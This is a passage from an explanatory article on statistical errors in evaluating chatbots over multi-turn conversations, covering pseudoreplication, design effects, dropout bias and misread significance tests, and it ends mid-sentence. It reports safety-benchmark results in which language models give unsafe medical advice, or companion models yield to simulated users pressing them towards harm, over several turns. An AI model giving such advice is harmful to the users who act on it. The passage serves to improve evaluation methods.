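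Flexibility in analysis does not always change the answer. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* recalculated 249 results with three fixed sets of electrodes. The results correlated at about 0.95 to 0.98 across the sets, and the paper concluded that flexible electrode choice had not greatly influenced its findings. Part of that agreement comes from real differences in size among the 249 results, so the correlations don't establish a false-positive rate. But the agreement fits the arithmetic for conversations, where moving a phase boundary by one exchange adds little error and switching to a nearly unrelated measure adds much more.

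### More choices and cheaper attempts in AI evaluation

Evaluations run entirely with language models involve further choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists many, including the model version, the prompt wording, the randomness setting and how to treat refusals. In an evaluation like AURA's, the evaluator has to make these choices for the chatbot, the simulated user and, if it is also a language model, the judge.

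To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen earlier. The experiment used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which combine to make 2,430 versions. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

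The results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0, where a negative result means that estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, each from a defensible set-up. The researcher could even pick three models from different companies that showed the same effect out of a larger set, and their agreement would look like a check on the finding.

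Some of this spread is presumably real, because models and questions differ, and some is noise, so it is not a false-positive rate. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The exercise shows that the choice of set-up can decide the conclusion, which is a problem even when each result is accurate.

Low cost makes the search easier. Vaccaro notes that researchers also have choices to make in studies with human participants, but recruiting and paying people limits how many variations they can try. Traditional AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard scores leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents offer many choices, and each trial takes seconds and costs pennies.

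Rerunning an evaluation also raises the chance of a false positive faster than reanalyzing the same data. Each run of 40 new conversations adds an independent chance of a false positive, while tests on a new split of the same 40 are mostly affected by the same noise as before. If A and B are equally good and the phases are independent, one evaluation has a 14.3% chance of at least one significant phase. That chance rises to 54% over five separate runs and 79% over ten.

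Researchers may also be tempted to add conversations to an existing run and test again until a result is significant. With simulated users, a short script could do this overnight. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 20 observations per group, tests again after adding one to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This gives a false-positive rate of 16.3% for a single measure, before any split into phases.

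A report on the fifth run can leave out the first four, and Vaccaro points out that publishing the code lets others reproduce only the final set-up. If the company had kept all five runs of the coaching evaluation, it could have pooled them to get 100 conversations per arm, reducing the standard error of the difference from 3.2 points to 1.4.

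## How many independent observations does a phase contain?

In the coaching example, a five-exchange phase has 100 scores per arm, five from each of 20 conversations. The p-values so far come from 20 observations per arm, each the average of one conversation's five scores. Entering all 100 scores separately gives much smaller p-values from the same data.

If half of the variation in exchange scores comes from differences between conversations, a standard test on the separate scores lowers the p-value from 0.21 to 0.03 in the middle phase and from 0.033 to 0.0002 in the late phase, even though the evaluator has run no more conversations and has no new information about either chatbot.

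This mistake is called pseudoreplication. It means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert made the term widely known in a 1984 critique of how field experiments were designed and analysed.

### Why exchanges in one conversation resemble each other

A talkative user raises the scores throughout a conversation, and a difficult topic can lower several scores in a row. Exchanges also affect each other directly. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) describes how a language model bases each reply on everything said so far, the user responds to that reply, and the model's next reply depends on both.

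A standard test assumes that, within an arm, one score gives no information about another, so the effect of getting one talkative user soon averages out. But five scores from the same talkative user are all off in the same direction, and averaging them leaves most of the error in place. The test then underestimates how much the arm's average would vary with 20 new conversations, so the standard error and p-value are too small.

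### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the exchanges in a conversation are. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between conversations:

ICC = variance between conversations / (variance between conversations + variance within conversations)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the scores of two exchanges from the same conversation. At an ICC of 0, two exchanges from one conversation are no more alike than two from different conversations. At an ICC of 1, all the exchanges in a conversation have the same score, so scoring a second one adds no information.

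If each conversation contributes k exchanges, the variance of the arm's average is larger than it would be with independent scores by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

The variance of the sum of k correlated scores is made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and each covariance is the ICC times the variance of a single score. If the scores were independent, only the k variances would remain. Dividing the variance of the correlated sum by that of the independent sum gives the formula, 1 + (k − 1) × ICC.

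For five exchanges and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 exchanges in an arm then provide as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the true standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the standard test's.

The table applies the formula to two arms of 20 conversations, with five exchanges per conversation. The last column gives the approximate chance that a test treating each exchange as an independent observation is significant at the 5% threshold when the arms do not differ. This calculation assumes normally distributed scores.

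| ICC | Design effect | Independent exchanges per arm | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 50 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 25 | 33% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 39% |

At an ICC of 0.5, testing a single phase this way gives a false finding more often than testing three phases properly, which gives one at most about 14% of the time.

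Longer conversations add very little information. Using all 15 exchanges triples the number of scores per arm to 300, but the design effect rises to 8, so the scores carry about as much information as 38 independent exchanges. Twenty conversations of any length could never provide more than the equivalent of 20 / 0.5 = 40. But doubling the number of conversations would double the information.

Even a low ICC matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come in families of similar wording. With 25 prompts per family and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the prompts provide about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. Medical researchers use the same formula to calculate how much larger a sample has to be when patients share a clinic, as in *Intra-cluster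 correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*.

The formula is approximate for conversations because it assumes that every pair of exchanges in a conversation is equally correlated, while neighbouring exchanges are often more alike than distant ones. If conversations differ in length, their average length is a reasonable value for k (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*).

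### Recalculating AURA's phase averages

When Tang and Shang compared the average quality of AURA's 30% version with the baseline's, they got p = 0.006 with d = 0.392 in the early phase, and p = 0.013 with d = 0.378 in the middle phase. With n observations in each arm, the test statistic for two independent samples is

t = d × √(n / 2)

so anyone who knows d and the p-value can work out n. The early-phase p-value requires a t of about 2.77, which means about 100 observations per arm. That is 20 conversations times five exchanges. The middle-phase figures fit about 88 per arm, perhaps because some exchanges were missing.

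With n = 20 and the same values of d, the p-values would be about 0.22 for the early phase and 0.24 for the middle phase. These recalculations are not in the paper, and they assume arms of equal size and the ordinary t-test that Tang and Shang say they used.

They also assume that d would stay the same if the test used conversation averages. That is exactly true only at an ICC of 1. At any lower value, averaging removes some of the noise, which raises d and lowers the p-value. The possible range is wide:

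| ICC | Early phase, p-value | Middle phase, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The early result stays significant only if the ICC is below about 0.22, and the middle result only if it is below about 0.16. Tang and Shang do not report the ICC, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. In the early phase, a difference of 0.049 and a d of 0.392 imply that single exchange scores had a standard deviation of 0.125. In the phase table, the change from exchange 1 to exchange 5 has a standard deviation of 0.169 for the baseline and 0.101 for the 30% version. If two scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r). Solving for r, which estimates the ICC, gives about 0.38 in the early phase, and the same steps give about 0.33 in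 the middle phase.

With those values as the ICC, both p-values are about 0.09. The ICC estimates are imprecise because they use 20 conversations per arm and only the first and last exchange of each phase. But the ICC would have to be much lower than estimated for either result to be significant.

Average quality over whole conversations points the same way. The 30% version averaged 0.553 (standard deviation 0.102) and the baseline 0.513 (standard deviation 0.127). Tang and Shang report no test of this difference. If the standard deviations describe the 20 conversation averages in each arm, as the note under their table suggests, the p-value is about 0.28. If they describe single exchanges, an ICC of 0.35 would again give a p-value of about 0.09.

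The test for the late decline of the 15% version does not have this problem. It used one value per conversation, the change from exchange 11 to exchange 15, so its sample size was the number of conversations.

### How much difference does it make in real conversations?

Schessl measured how many findings disappear when the analysis accounts for which conversation each exchange came from. The data were 11,639 exchanges from 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbots. A language model labelled each exchange for manipulative behaviour by the chatbot and for two other features. Schessl then tested whether 66 numerical measures were associated with these labels. Some measures described a single exchange, for example how far its meaning had moved from that of the previous one, and others were running totals.

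There were 113 tests, which did not cover every pairing of measure and label. When Schessl pooled the exchanges and treated them as independent, 65 associations were significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Each of these then had to pass two further checks.

One check reduces the sample size according to each series' autocorrelation, or how closely it follows its own previous value. If the measure has an autocorrelation of 0.8 and the label 0.33, their product is 0.264, and 200 exchanges count as 200 × (1 − 0.264) / (1 + 0.264), or about 116. In Schessl's worked example, this correction raises a p-value from 0.034 to 0.11. The other check repeatedly draws whole conversations at random and measures how much the association varies between draws.

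Only 35 of the 65 associations survived, a loss of 46%. (These numbers are from the paper's latest version and differ from earlier ones.) All 65 would have passed the autocorrelation check alone, so every loss came from resampling conversations. The autocorrelation check corrects only for how scores follow each other within a conversation, not for differences between conversations, which made up 40% of the variation in the manipulation label. In one case, a running total had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulation over 11,395 exchanges, which is significant at any usual threshold in a pooled test. Resampling whole conversations gave p = 0.059, and the correlation within conversations was only 0.024.

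Some of the 30 lost associations may be real, because a stricter test also misses real ones. To measure how often pooled tests produce false positives, Schessl simulated data sets of the same size with no real associations. If either the measure or the label had no autocorrelation, pooled tests were significant in about the expected 5% of cases. If both were strongly autocorrelated, the rate reached 70.6%. With labels about as persistent as the real ones, it reached 20.1%. The stricter procedure's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.2%.

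The 46% is specific to this data set. One user supplied 79.1% of the exchanges, and a different treatment of missing values at the start of conversations gives 36%. Schessl also analysed four public collections of conversations between people, and the losses there were much smaller:

| Data | Conversations | Significant when pooled | Survived | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schessl's chatbot conversations | 202 | 65 | 35 | 46% |
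| DailyDialog (everyday dialogues) | 2,000 | 23 | 23 | 0% |
| MELD (dialogues with sentiment labels) | 1,015 | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 1,150 | 19 | 18 | 5% |
| AnnoMI (counselling demonstrations) | 133 | 21 | 17 | 19% |

In the three collections with the smallest losses, the labels had almost no positive autocorrelation. For instance, knowing whether one remark is a question barely helps predict whether the next one is. These collections also contain at least a thousand conversations each. For the counselling data, Schessl calculated the same 24 confidence intervals twice, first by drawing single utterances and then by drawing whole recordings. Drawing whole recordings made the typical interval 1.7 times as wide and one interval four times as wide.

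These small losses should not much reassure an evaluator comparing two chatbots. Schessl's labels can change from one exchange to the next, and pooled tests work well when the labels change often. But the arm never changes during a conversation, because every exchange is with the same version of the chatbot. The full design effect therefore applies to a comparison of arms.

Evaluators do run pooled tests of this kind. Schessl checked 30 papers by hand and found five that pooled turns or responses without allowing for dependence, one of them with 15,345 responses. Most of the other papers reported no such tests, and the 30 were a convenience sample, so they do not show how common the mistake is.

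### Analysing conversations instead of exchanges

The simplest remedy is to give each conversation one score per phase. For the coaching chatbots, the evaluator averages exchanges 11 to 15 within each conversation, then uses an ordinary t-test to compare the 20 averages in one arm with the 20 in the other. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the ICC, because any similarity between the five exchanges is already reflected in how much the averages vary. The t-test also requires a larger difference between the arms for significance when there are fewer conversations.

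Averaging each user's exchanges within a phase works best when conversations are about equally long. If some users leave after exchange 12, their late-phase averages are based on two exchanges instead of five, so they are noisier but get the same weight as the others. Averaging also discards any change within the phase.

Cluster-robust standard errors let the evaluator keep every exchange in the analysis. The calculation has three steps:

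1. Subtract the arm's average from each exchange score.
2. Add up these deviations within each conversation.
3. Square the totals and base the standard error on their sum.

Independent deviations within a conversation mostly cancel out, so their total is small, but deviations that all point the same way produce a large total and a large standard error. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times the uncorrected ones, according to work by Evan Miller cited in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026).

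The evaluator can also resample whole conversations, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. For the late phase, the computer draws 20 conversations at random from A's 20, allowing repeats, and does the same for B. It keeps all five late exchanges of every conversation it draws and calculates the difference between the arms. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Drawing single exchanges instead would repeat the mistake of treating exchanges from the same conversation as independent.

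Both methods can fail with few conversations. The basic cluster-robust formula measures deviations from an average calculated from the same conversations, which makes the deviations slightly too small. The bootstrap resamples only those conversations, so it underestimates the variation by about the same amount. If conversations are equally long and their averages are normally distributed, the basic version of either method gives false positives about 6% of the time with 20 conversations per arm and about 12% with five. Schessl notes that very unequal groups can also cause too many false positives, and that statisticians have developed corrections for small samples.

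Anglin tested the cluster bootstrap on simulated data in which each person had written about 30 texts and a classifier labelled roughly 90% of texts correctly. With fewer than 20 people, the 95% intervals for the classifier's accuracy contained the true value less than 90% of the time. A version that also resampled the texts within each person, and added one artificial person to stabilize the estimate, produced intervals that contained the true value 94.7% of the time with 20 people. But resampling at both levels made the intervals too wide when each person had written only a few texts, which is closer to a phase of five exchanges. The exact figures also may not carry over to chatbot comparisons, because it is harder to calculate a reliable interval for accuracy near 90% than for an average score.

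With 20 conversations of equal length per arm, the safest of the three choices is therefore to take one average per conversation and compare the arms with a t-test. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates variation between and within conversations together and can use all the phases at once.

### Repeated runs of the same simulated user

Counting each conversation as one observation may still overstate the evidence when a language model plays the users. AURA's 20 conversations per arm came from running each of four student characters five times, and two runs of one character are probably more alike than conversations with two different students. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives an extreme example of this error, in which a researcher treats 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals far too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust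 large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

Extra runs are subject to the same limit as extra exchanges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer was correct. On their main set of questions, the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. No number of repeated judgments could be worth more than 1 / ICC, or two at most. Having a judge score every exchange ten times therefore adds little precision and no new conversations. Runs of a simulated user probably vary more than repeated judgments of one fixed text, because the conversation can take a different course each time.

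How much this matters for AURA depends on the claim. The same four characters appear in every arm, so a character who always gives high-scoring answers raises every arm's average equally and does not distort the comparison. For a claim about these four characters, it is reasonable to count 20 conversations per arm. A claim about students in general also depends on how much AURA's advantage varies between students, and the evaluation sampled only four. A test of that claim would calculate the difference between the arms for each character and analyse those four differences. With only four differences, their average must be at least 3.2 times its standard error to be significant, compared with 2.0 times for two arms of 20 independent conversations.

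*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, accounts for this by resampling whole personas when it calculates confidence intervals. With only four personas, this method would have the same small-sample problem as resampling a handful of conversations. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by writing 20 personas and running each once per arm, which takes no more conversations than running four personas five times each.

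## What else can make one phase look different from another?

Correcting for multiple tests and counting conversations instead of exchanges both reduce false findings caused by chance. Neither helps if the late phase contains a different selection of conversations from the early phase, or if the phases leave out part of what happened. In those cases, a larger evaluation would only make the misleading result more statistically significant.

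### Conversations that end early

Suppose versions A and B of the coaching chatbot get equally good answers from the same type of user. Each version has ten talkative users, who score 70 at every exchange, and ten terse users, who score 50. All 20 of version A's users stay to the end, but version B irritates its terse users, and six of them leave after exchange 10.

| Phase | Version A | Version B | Difference (B − A) |
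|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 (20 conversations) | 60 (20 conversations) | 0 |
| Middle | 60 (20 conversations) | 60 (20 conversations) | 0 |
| Late | 60 (20 conversations) | 64.3 (14 conversations) | +4.3 |

B's late average is (10 × 70 + 4 × 50) / 14 = 64.3. B has driven away six of its 20 users, but an evaluator who saw only the averages might conclude that it improves as the conversation goes on.

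The evaluator can check for this problem by recalculating the early average using only the conversations that reached the late phase. B's 14 such conversations also averaged 64.3 in the early phase, so their average did not improve. The evaluator should also report how many conversations each arm has in each phase, and treat early endings as a separate result.

Measuring change within each conversation also works in this example, because it compares each remaining user with themselves and none of them changes. It fails if users leave because their conversations are going badly. If B loses the users whose scores are falling and A keeps them, A will show a late decline that B doesn't.

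### Hernán's argument

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare risks year by year. A hazard ratio is the rate of new events, such as heart attacks, in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, counting only people who have not yet had the event. In a 2010 commentary, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán discussed a trial of hormone therapy where the hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after six years, so the therapy seemed to harm women at first and protect them later.

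Hernán's explanation was that some women were more susceptible than others in ways nobody had measured. If the therapy was harmful, susceptible women in the treated group had their events sooner, so the treated women who remained were less susceptible on average than those remaining on placebo. Random assignment had made the groups comparable at the start but could not keep the remaining women comparable, a point Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018) also stress in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*. Hazard ratios for separate periods can vary for this reason alone, according to *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*.

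The size of this bias depends on how many people have left the comparison and how much their risks differed. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that doubled the risk throughout (*Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, 2025). In one set, half the participants had a hidden trait that multiplied their risk by ten, and more than half of all participants had an event within ten years. The estimated hazard ratio was typically about 1.7 in year 2 and only 1.2 by year 10. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, the same trait caused little bias.

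Abrahamowicz and colleagues doubt that hidden susceptibility explains the whole pattern in the hormone trial. When half the participants were susceptible, the treatment falsely appeared protective only if the hidden trait multiplied the risk by 20 or more, far more than most known risk factors do. The trial's late ratio was also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.14). By the same logic, one early ending among 20 conversations should rarely distort a late phase much, but ten early endings could reverse the result.

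### When do safe conversations first fail?

Selection is unavoidable in evaluations of when a chatbot first gives an unsafe reply, because each conversation can have only one first failure. The conversations that have not yet failed are called the risk set, which shrinks with each failure.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight language models on 500 medical scenarios, each with three fixed user messages. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. In the next two, the user seeks the same advice in other ways, for example by asking what another patient would receive. A language model judged every reply, counting it as unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose.

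The last column below is not in the paper but follows from its counts of how each conversation went.

| Turn | Unsafe share of all 4,000 replies | Conversations with no earlier unsafe reply | First failures | Failure rate among those still safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% |

More than half of the third replies were unsafe, but 89% of those came in conversations that had already failed. Only about one in six of the remaining conversations failed for the first time at turn 3. (The rate is 12%, or 131 of 1,092, if the risk set leaves out conversations in which an earlier reply had disclosed some relevant medication information without giving usable advice.)

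The low failure rate at turn 3 partly reflects which models still had conversations left, so it does not show that the models had become more careful. Each model began with 500 conversations, but by turn 3 the three safest, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, supplied 61% of the risk set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 41 conversations left, and 27 of them failed at that turn. Weighting every model equally raises the turn 3 rate from 16.5% to 26.4%. Every model's own rate still fell between turns 2 and 3, but selection also happens within each model, because the scenarios that most easily produce unsafe advice drop out first.

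The same selection complicates comparisons between models. Jamil and Schmitt report that Llama 4 Maverick gave at least one unsafe reply in 90.6% of 500 scenarios, and DeepSeek v4 Pro in 86.6%. Yet Llama had the lower "collapse" rate, the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later became unsafe, at 79.5% against DeepSeek's 81.9%. This rate excludes scenarios in which the model failed at turn 1, which were 55.0% of Llama's and 24.8% of DeepSeek's. Llama's rate covers only the 219 scenarios in which it began safely. Jamil and Schmitt warn against using the collapse rate alone to rank models.

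The study shows that testing only the first reply misses many failures. Of the 2,864 conversations that ever became unsafe, 63% had no unsafe reply at turn 1. The study can't show that safeguards weaken with time, because the questions changed as well. The first message was a direct request and the second reworded it, and failure rates varied widely with the new wording. Among conversations that began safely, 21.5% became unsafe at turn 2 when the user asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy, compared with 79.9% when the user mentioned someone else's treatment. To separate wording from timing, an evaluator would have to ask the same question at different turns in different conversations.

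### Does "most failures came later" mean that risk grew?

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timing differently, by comparing separate sets of dialogues lasting one, three, five and seven turns. Ten language models played companions, such as friends or romantic partners, while another model played a user who pressed them towards harmful behaviour. On average, 9.80% of the one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 19.71% of the three-turn, 25.08% of the five-turn and 28.14% of the seven-turn dialogues.

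Even if the risk of failure is the same at every turn, most first failures in a seven-turn dialogue can come after turn 1, because six of the seven turns do. Liao and colleagues describe a delayed onset in seven-turn dialogues because 16.42% of the unsafe ones first failed at turn 1 and 83.58% first failed later. If a constant 4.6% of the dialogues still safe had failed at each turn, 28.14% would have failed by turn 7, and 16.4% of those failures would have come at turn 1. That nearly matches the reported share, so the share is not evidence that the risk grew.

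The published figures allow two estimates of the failure rate per turn among dialogues that were still safe. The first uses the turns at which seven-turn dialogues first failed. The second compares the separate sets, assuming that longer dialogues begin like shorter ones.

| Turns | From dates of first failure | From dialogues of different lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| 2–3 | 6.1% | 5.7% |
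| 4–5 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 6–7 | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Both estimates fall after turn 3, probably in large part because the most vulnerable dialogues had already failed. At seven turns, 57.91% of Qwen3-32B's dialogues were unsafe, compared with 5.39% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, so the dialogues that were still safe came increasingly from the safer models.

The two estimates disagree most about turn 1, which may be due to how Liao and colleagues dated the failures. The judge read each whole dialogue and quoted evidence for an unsafe verdict, and Liao and colleagues counted the earliest quoted turn as the first failure. If the judge quoted a blatant later reply but not a milder early one, the recorded turn would be too late. If 9.8% of the seven-turn dialogues really failed at turn 1, that turn would account for about 35% of all failures instead of 16%.

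The study also lost some dialogues because the simulated user's safety filter stopped them. The losses grew from 111 of 13,000 one-turn dialogues to 262 of 13,000 seven-turn ones, and the lost dialogues may have been the most harmful. Even if all 262 had been unsafe, the unsafe rate for seven-turn dialogues would have risen only from 28.1% to about 29.6%. Any evaluator with missing conversations can do the same worst-case calculation.

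### How many conversations are in AURA's late phase?

The AURA evaluation may also have lost conversations. Tang and Shang state that every phase result uses 20 conversations per arm. But working back from the t and d they report for the late decline of the version that explored 15% of the time (t = −2.357, d = −0.862), as with the phase averages, gives about 15. The same calculation for the whole-conversation result of the 30% version gives 20, as stated.

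The means and standard deviations in the phase table also suggest about 15 conversations per arm. With 15, they give a t of about −2.36, very close to the published value. With 20, they would give a t of about −2.72 and a p-value of 0.010. Unequal arms of 20 and 12 conversations would fit about as well as 15 in each.

This is an inference from the numbers, because the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Some conversations may have ended early, since AURA's sessions stop after 15 exchanges or when the user ends them. The middle-phase averages also seemed to be missing some exchanges, which would fit a gradual loss of conversations. But unscored replies or a reporting error could produce the same mismatch. If conversations ended early, the late decline describes only those that lasted, and readers can't tell how many ended early in each arm.

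### The steps that no phase measures

AURA's phase changes leave out the steps from exchange 5 to 6 and from 10 to 11, so they may not add up to the change over the whole conversation.

| Arm | Sum of the three phase changes | Change over the whole conversation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.089 | −0.006 | −0.095 |
| 15% | −0.043 | +0.087 | +0.130 |
| 30% | +0.080 | +0.070 | −0.010 |
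| Decaying | +0.091 | +0.034 | −0.057 |

These sums are not in the paper. The 15% version's phase changes add up to the lowest total, 0.132 below the baseline's. Yet over the whole conversation, it gained the most, 0.093 more than the baseline. If all the figures come from the same conversations, the 15% version gained 0.225 more than the baseline in two steps that the phase table leaves out. That is larger than the late-phase difference of 0.126 that Tang and Shang set out to explain.

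The gap is also suspiciously large. If a single step varies about as much as the change across a phase, 0.225 is more than three standard errors, yet nothing in AURA's design happens at those two points. The figures may therefore be based on different sets of conversations. For example, a conversation that ended at exchange 12 could have counted towards the overall change but not the late one. The published tables don't show how much of the gap comes from the missing steps and how much from missing conversations.

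An evaluator can avoid the gaps by starting each phase's change at the last exchange of the previous phase, so that the changes run from exchange 1 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. If every conversation is complete, these changes add up exactly to the overall change. This method could greatly alter AURA's late result. If each missing step accounted for half of the left-over amount, the late change would be about −0.05 for the 15% version and −0.04 for the baseline, and the "collapse" would nearly disappear. The even split is an assumption, and the paper doesn't report the scores needed to check it.

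### Starting high and falling back

Because of regression to the mean, an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one, even if nothing about the chatbot or the user has changed. Part of any high score is luck, such as a question that happened to suit the user, and that luck is unlikely to repeat. If the first and last scores of a phase vary equally and have a correlation of r, conversations that start the phase x points above average will finish it an average of r × x points above. With a correlation of 0.4, a conversation that enters the late phase 10 points above average should finish about 4 points above, a fall of 6 points with no real deterioration.

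AURA's starting estimates show a similar pattern. In the 96 earlier conversations, asking for a concrete example had an expected gain of 0.288 after answers that scored low and weren't improving, but only 0.004 after answers that scored high and were improving. The type of question was the same, but low-scoring answers had more room to improve and were more likely to have been unusually poor.

The 15% version seems to have started the late phase with a very high score. Subtracting its late change from its final score gives about 0.65 at exchange 11, compared with about 0.46 for the baseline. Its score then fell to 0.538, almost exactly its average of 0.535 over the whole conversation, so calling the drop a "collapse" wrongly suggests that it ended below its usual level.

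Regression to a shared average could account for nearly all of the late difference. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.4 between exchanges 11 and 15, so a temporary gap should shrink by about 60% over that span. The gap at exchange 11 was about 0.20, so if it was temporary, it should have shrunk by about 0.12, which is close to the reported difference of 0.126.

This calculation assumes that the late changes and the final scores come from the same conversations, which is doubtful if only about 15 conversations per arm reached the end. A gap of 0.20 at a single exchange is also more than four standard errors, too large for luck alone to explain. Either the late-phase conversations were a different selection, or the 15% version really did better for a while around exchange 11. Neither possibility supports the explanation that the 15% version had been given a poor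 set of questions.

A scale's upper limit can produce a similar fall. A user who scores 98 out of 100 on the coaching scale can gain at most two points but lose up to 98, so an arm with many such users has little room to rise. AURA's average scores were far below the maximum of 1, but a user can reach the maximum on parts of the score well before the total reaches 1. Two of those parts, length and first-person pronouns, make up 40% of the total, and a user who has reached the maximum on both can only lose points on them.

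Tang and Shang set these limits so that about a quarter of real users' answers would reach them. A language model playing a student may write longer answers and reach the limits much more often, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. On the part of the score for specific details, 88.7% of the real answers scored zero and could only go up. An evaluator can check for both problems by counting how many conversations in each arm enter a phase at the top or bottom of each scale.

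## Does a significant late phase beside a non-significant early one show a change?

In the coaching example, version B leads by one point in the early phase (p = 0.75) and by seven points in the late phase (p = 0.033). Each test compares the two versions within a single phase, so the two results don't show that B's lead grew during the conversation. Even if the true lead is the same in both phases, the observed lead can be significant in only one of them.

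### Comparing two p-values

The statistician Andrew Gelman explained this mistake in a 2005 blog post, and he and Hal Stern developed the argument in a 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant (p = 0.012), but the second is not, because it is only one standard error from zero. The difference between them is 15. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so the difference is only 1.1 times its standard error. Two experiments measuring the same effect would differ by at least this much nearly three times in ten.

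The argument also applies when the p-values aren't close to 0.05. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. If the two come from identical experiments, the estimates still differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

One of the studies Gelman criticised in 2005 resembles a phase table. Researchers exposed chick brains to electromagnetic fields, tested the effect on calcium separately at each frequency, and then tried to explain why some frequencies gave significant results and others didn't.

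Mixed results are the most likely outcome when a small study measures a constant effect. Suppose B has the same true lead in all three phases and each phase test has 40% power, which in the coaching evaluation means a lead of about 5.5 points. If the phases are independent, all three tests are significant in 0.4³ = 6.4% of evaluations and none is significant in 0.6³ = 21.6%. The remaining 72% have both significant and non-significant phases, which an evaluator could read as a change over time. With a correlation of 0.5 between phases, the share with mixed results is still about 48%.

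### How common is the mistake?

Statisticians call it an interaction when the difference between arms depends on something else, such as the phase. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked whether neuroscientists test for interactions before claiming them. They read 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers could have made the mistake of comparing significance levels instead of testing the interaction. The researchers made this mistake at least once in 79 of those articles and tested the interaction correctly in the other 78.

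Nieuwenhuis and colleagues judged that in about a third of those 79 articles, the missing interaction test would have been significant anyway. They could not tell for the rest, where the mistake may have had serious consequences. Among 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience, they also found at least 25 that made the mistake and none that used the correct test.

Publicity did little to limit the damage. Cor and Sood (2022), in *Significant Error*, found that the 79 articles were cited 6,604 times between 2012 and 2015. Of the 97 citing articles they examined, only one mentioned a concern.

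Researchers who do test for an interaction sometimes then use separate tests to explain it. In *Interaction effect*, Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022) reviewed neuroscience papers from 2019 and 2020 and found 221 studies with a significant interaction. In 93.2% of them, the researchers interpreted the interaction by comparing pairs of groups or conditions. If they then sort the pairs into significant and non-significant ones, they are again treating a difference in significance as evidence of a difference in effect.

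For example, *Actor's Note* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool that suggests questions for actors keeping a journal in character. Twenty-nine actors wrote with and without the tool over two weeks, 14 using it first and 15 second. One survey scale measured how immersed they felt in the character's world. The interaction test, which checks whether the two groups changed differently, was not significant for immersion (p = 0.096). Kang and colleagues nevertheless report that immersion rose significantly from start to end in the group that used the tool second (p = 0.013), but did not change significantly in the group that used it first. Those two results do not establish that the order mattered for immersion. For mental effort, the interaction was significant (p = 0.002), which directly supports the claim that the groups changed differently.

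### How to test for a change

An interaction test for two phases subtracts the early difference between the arms from the late one and divides the result by its standard error:

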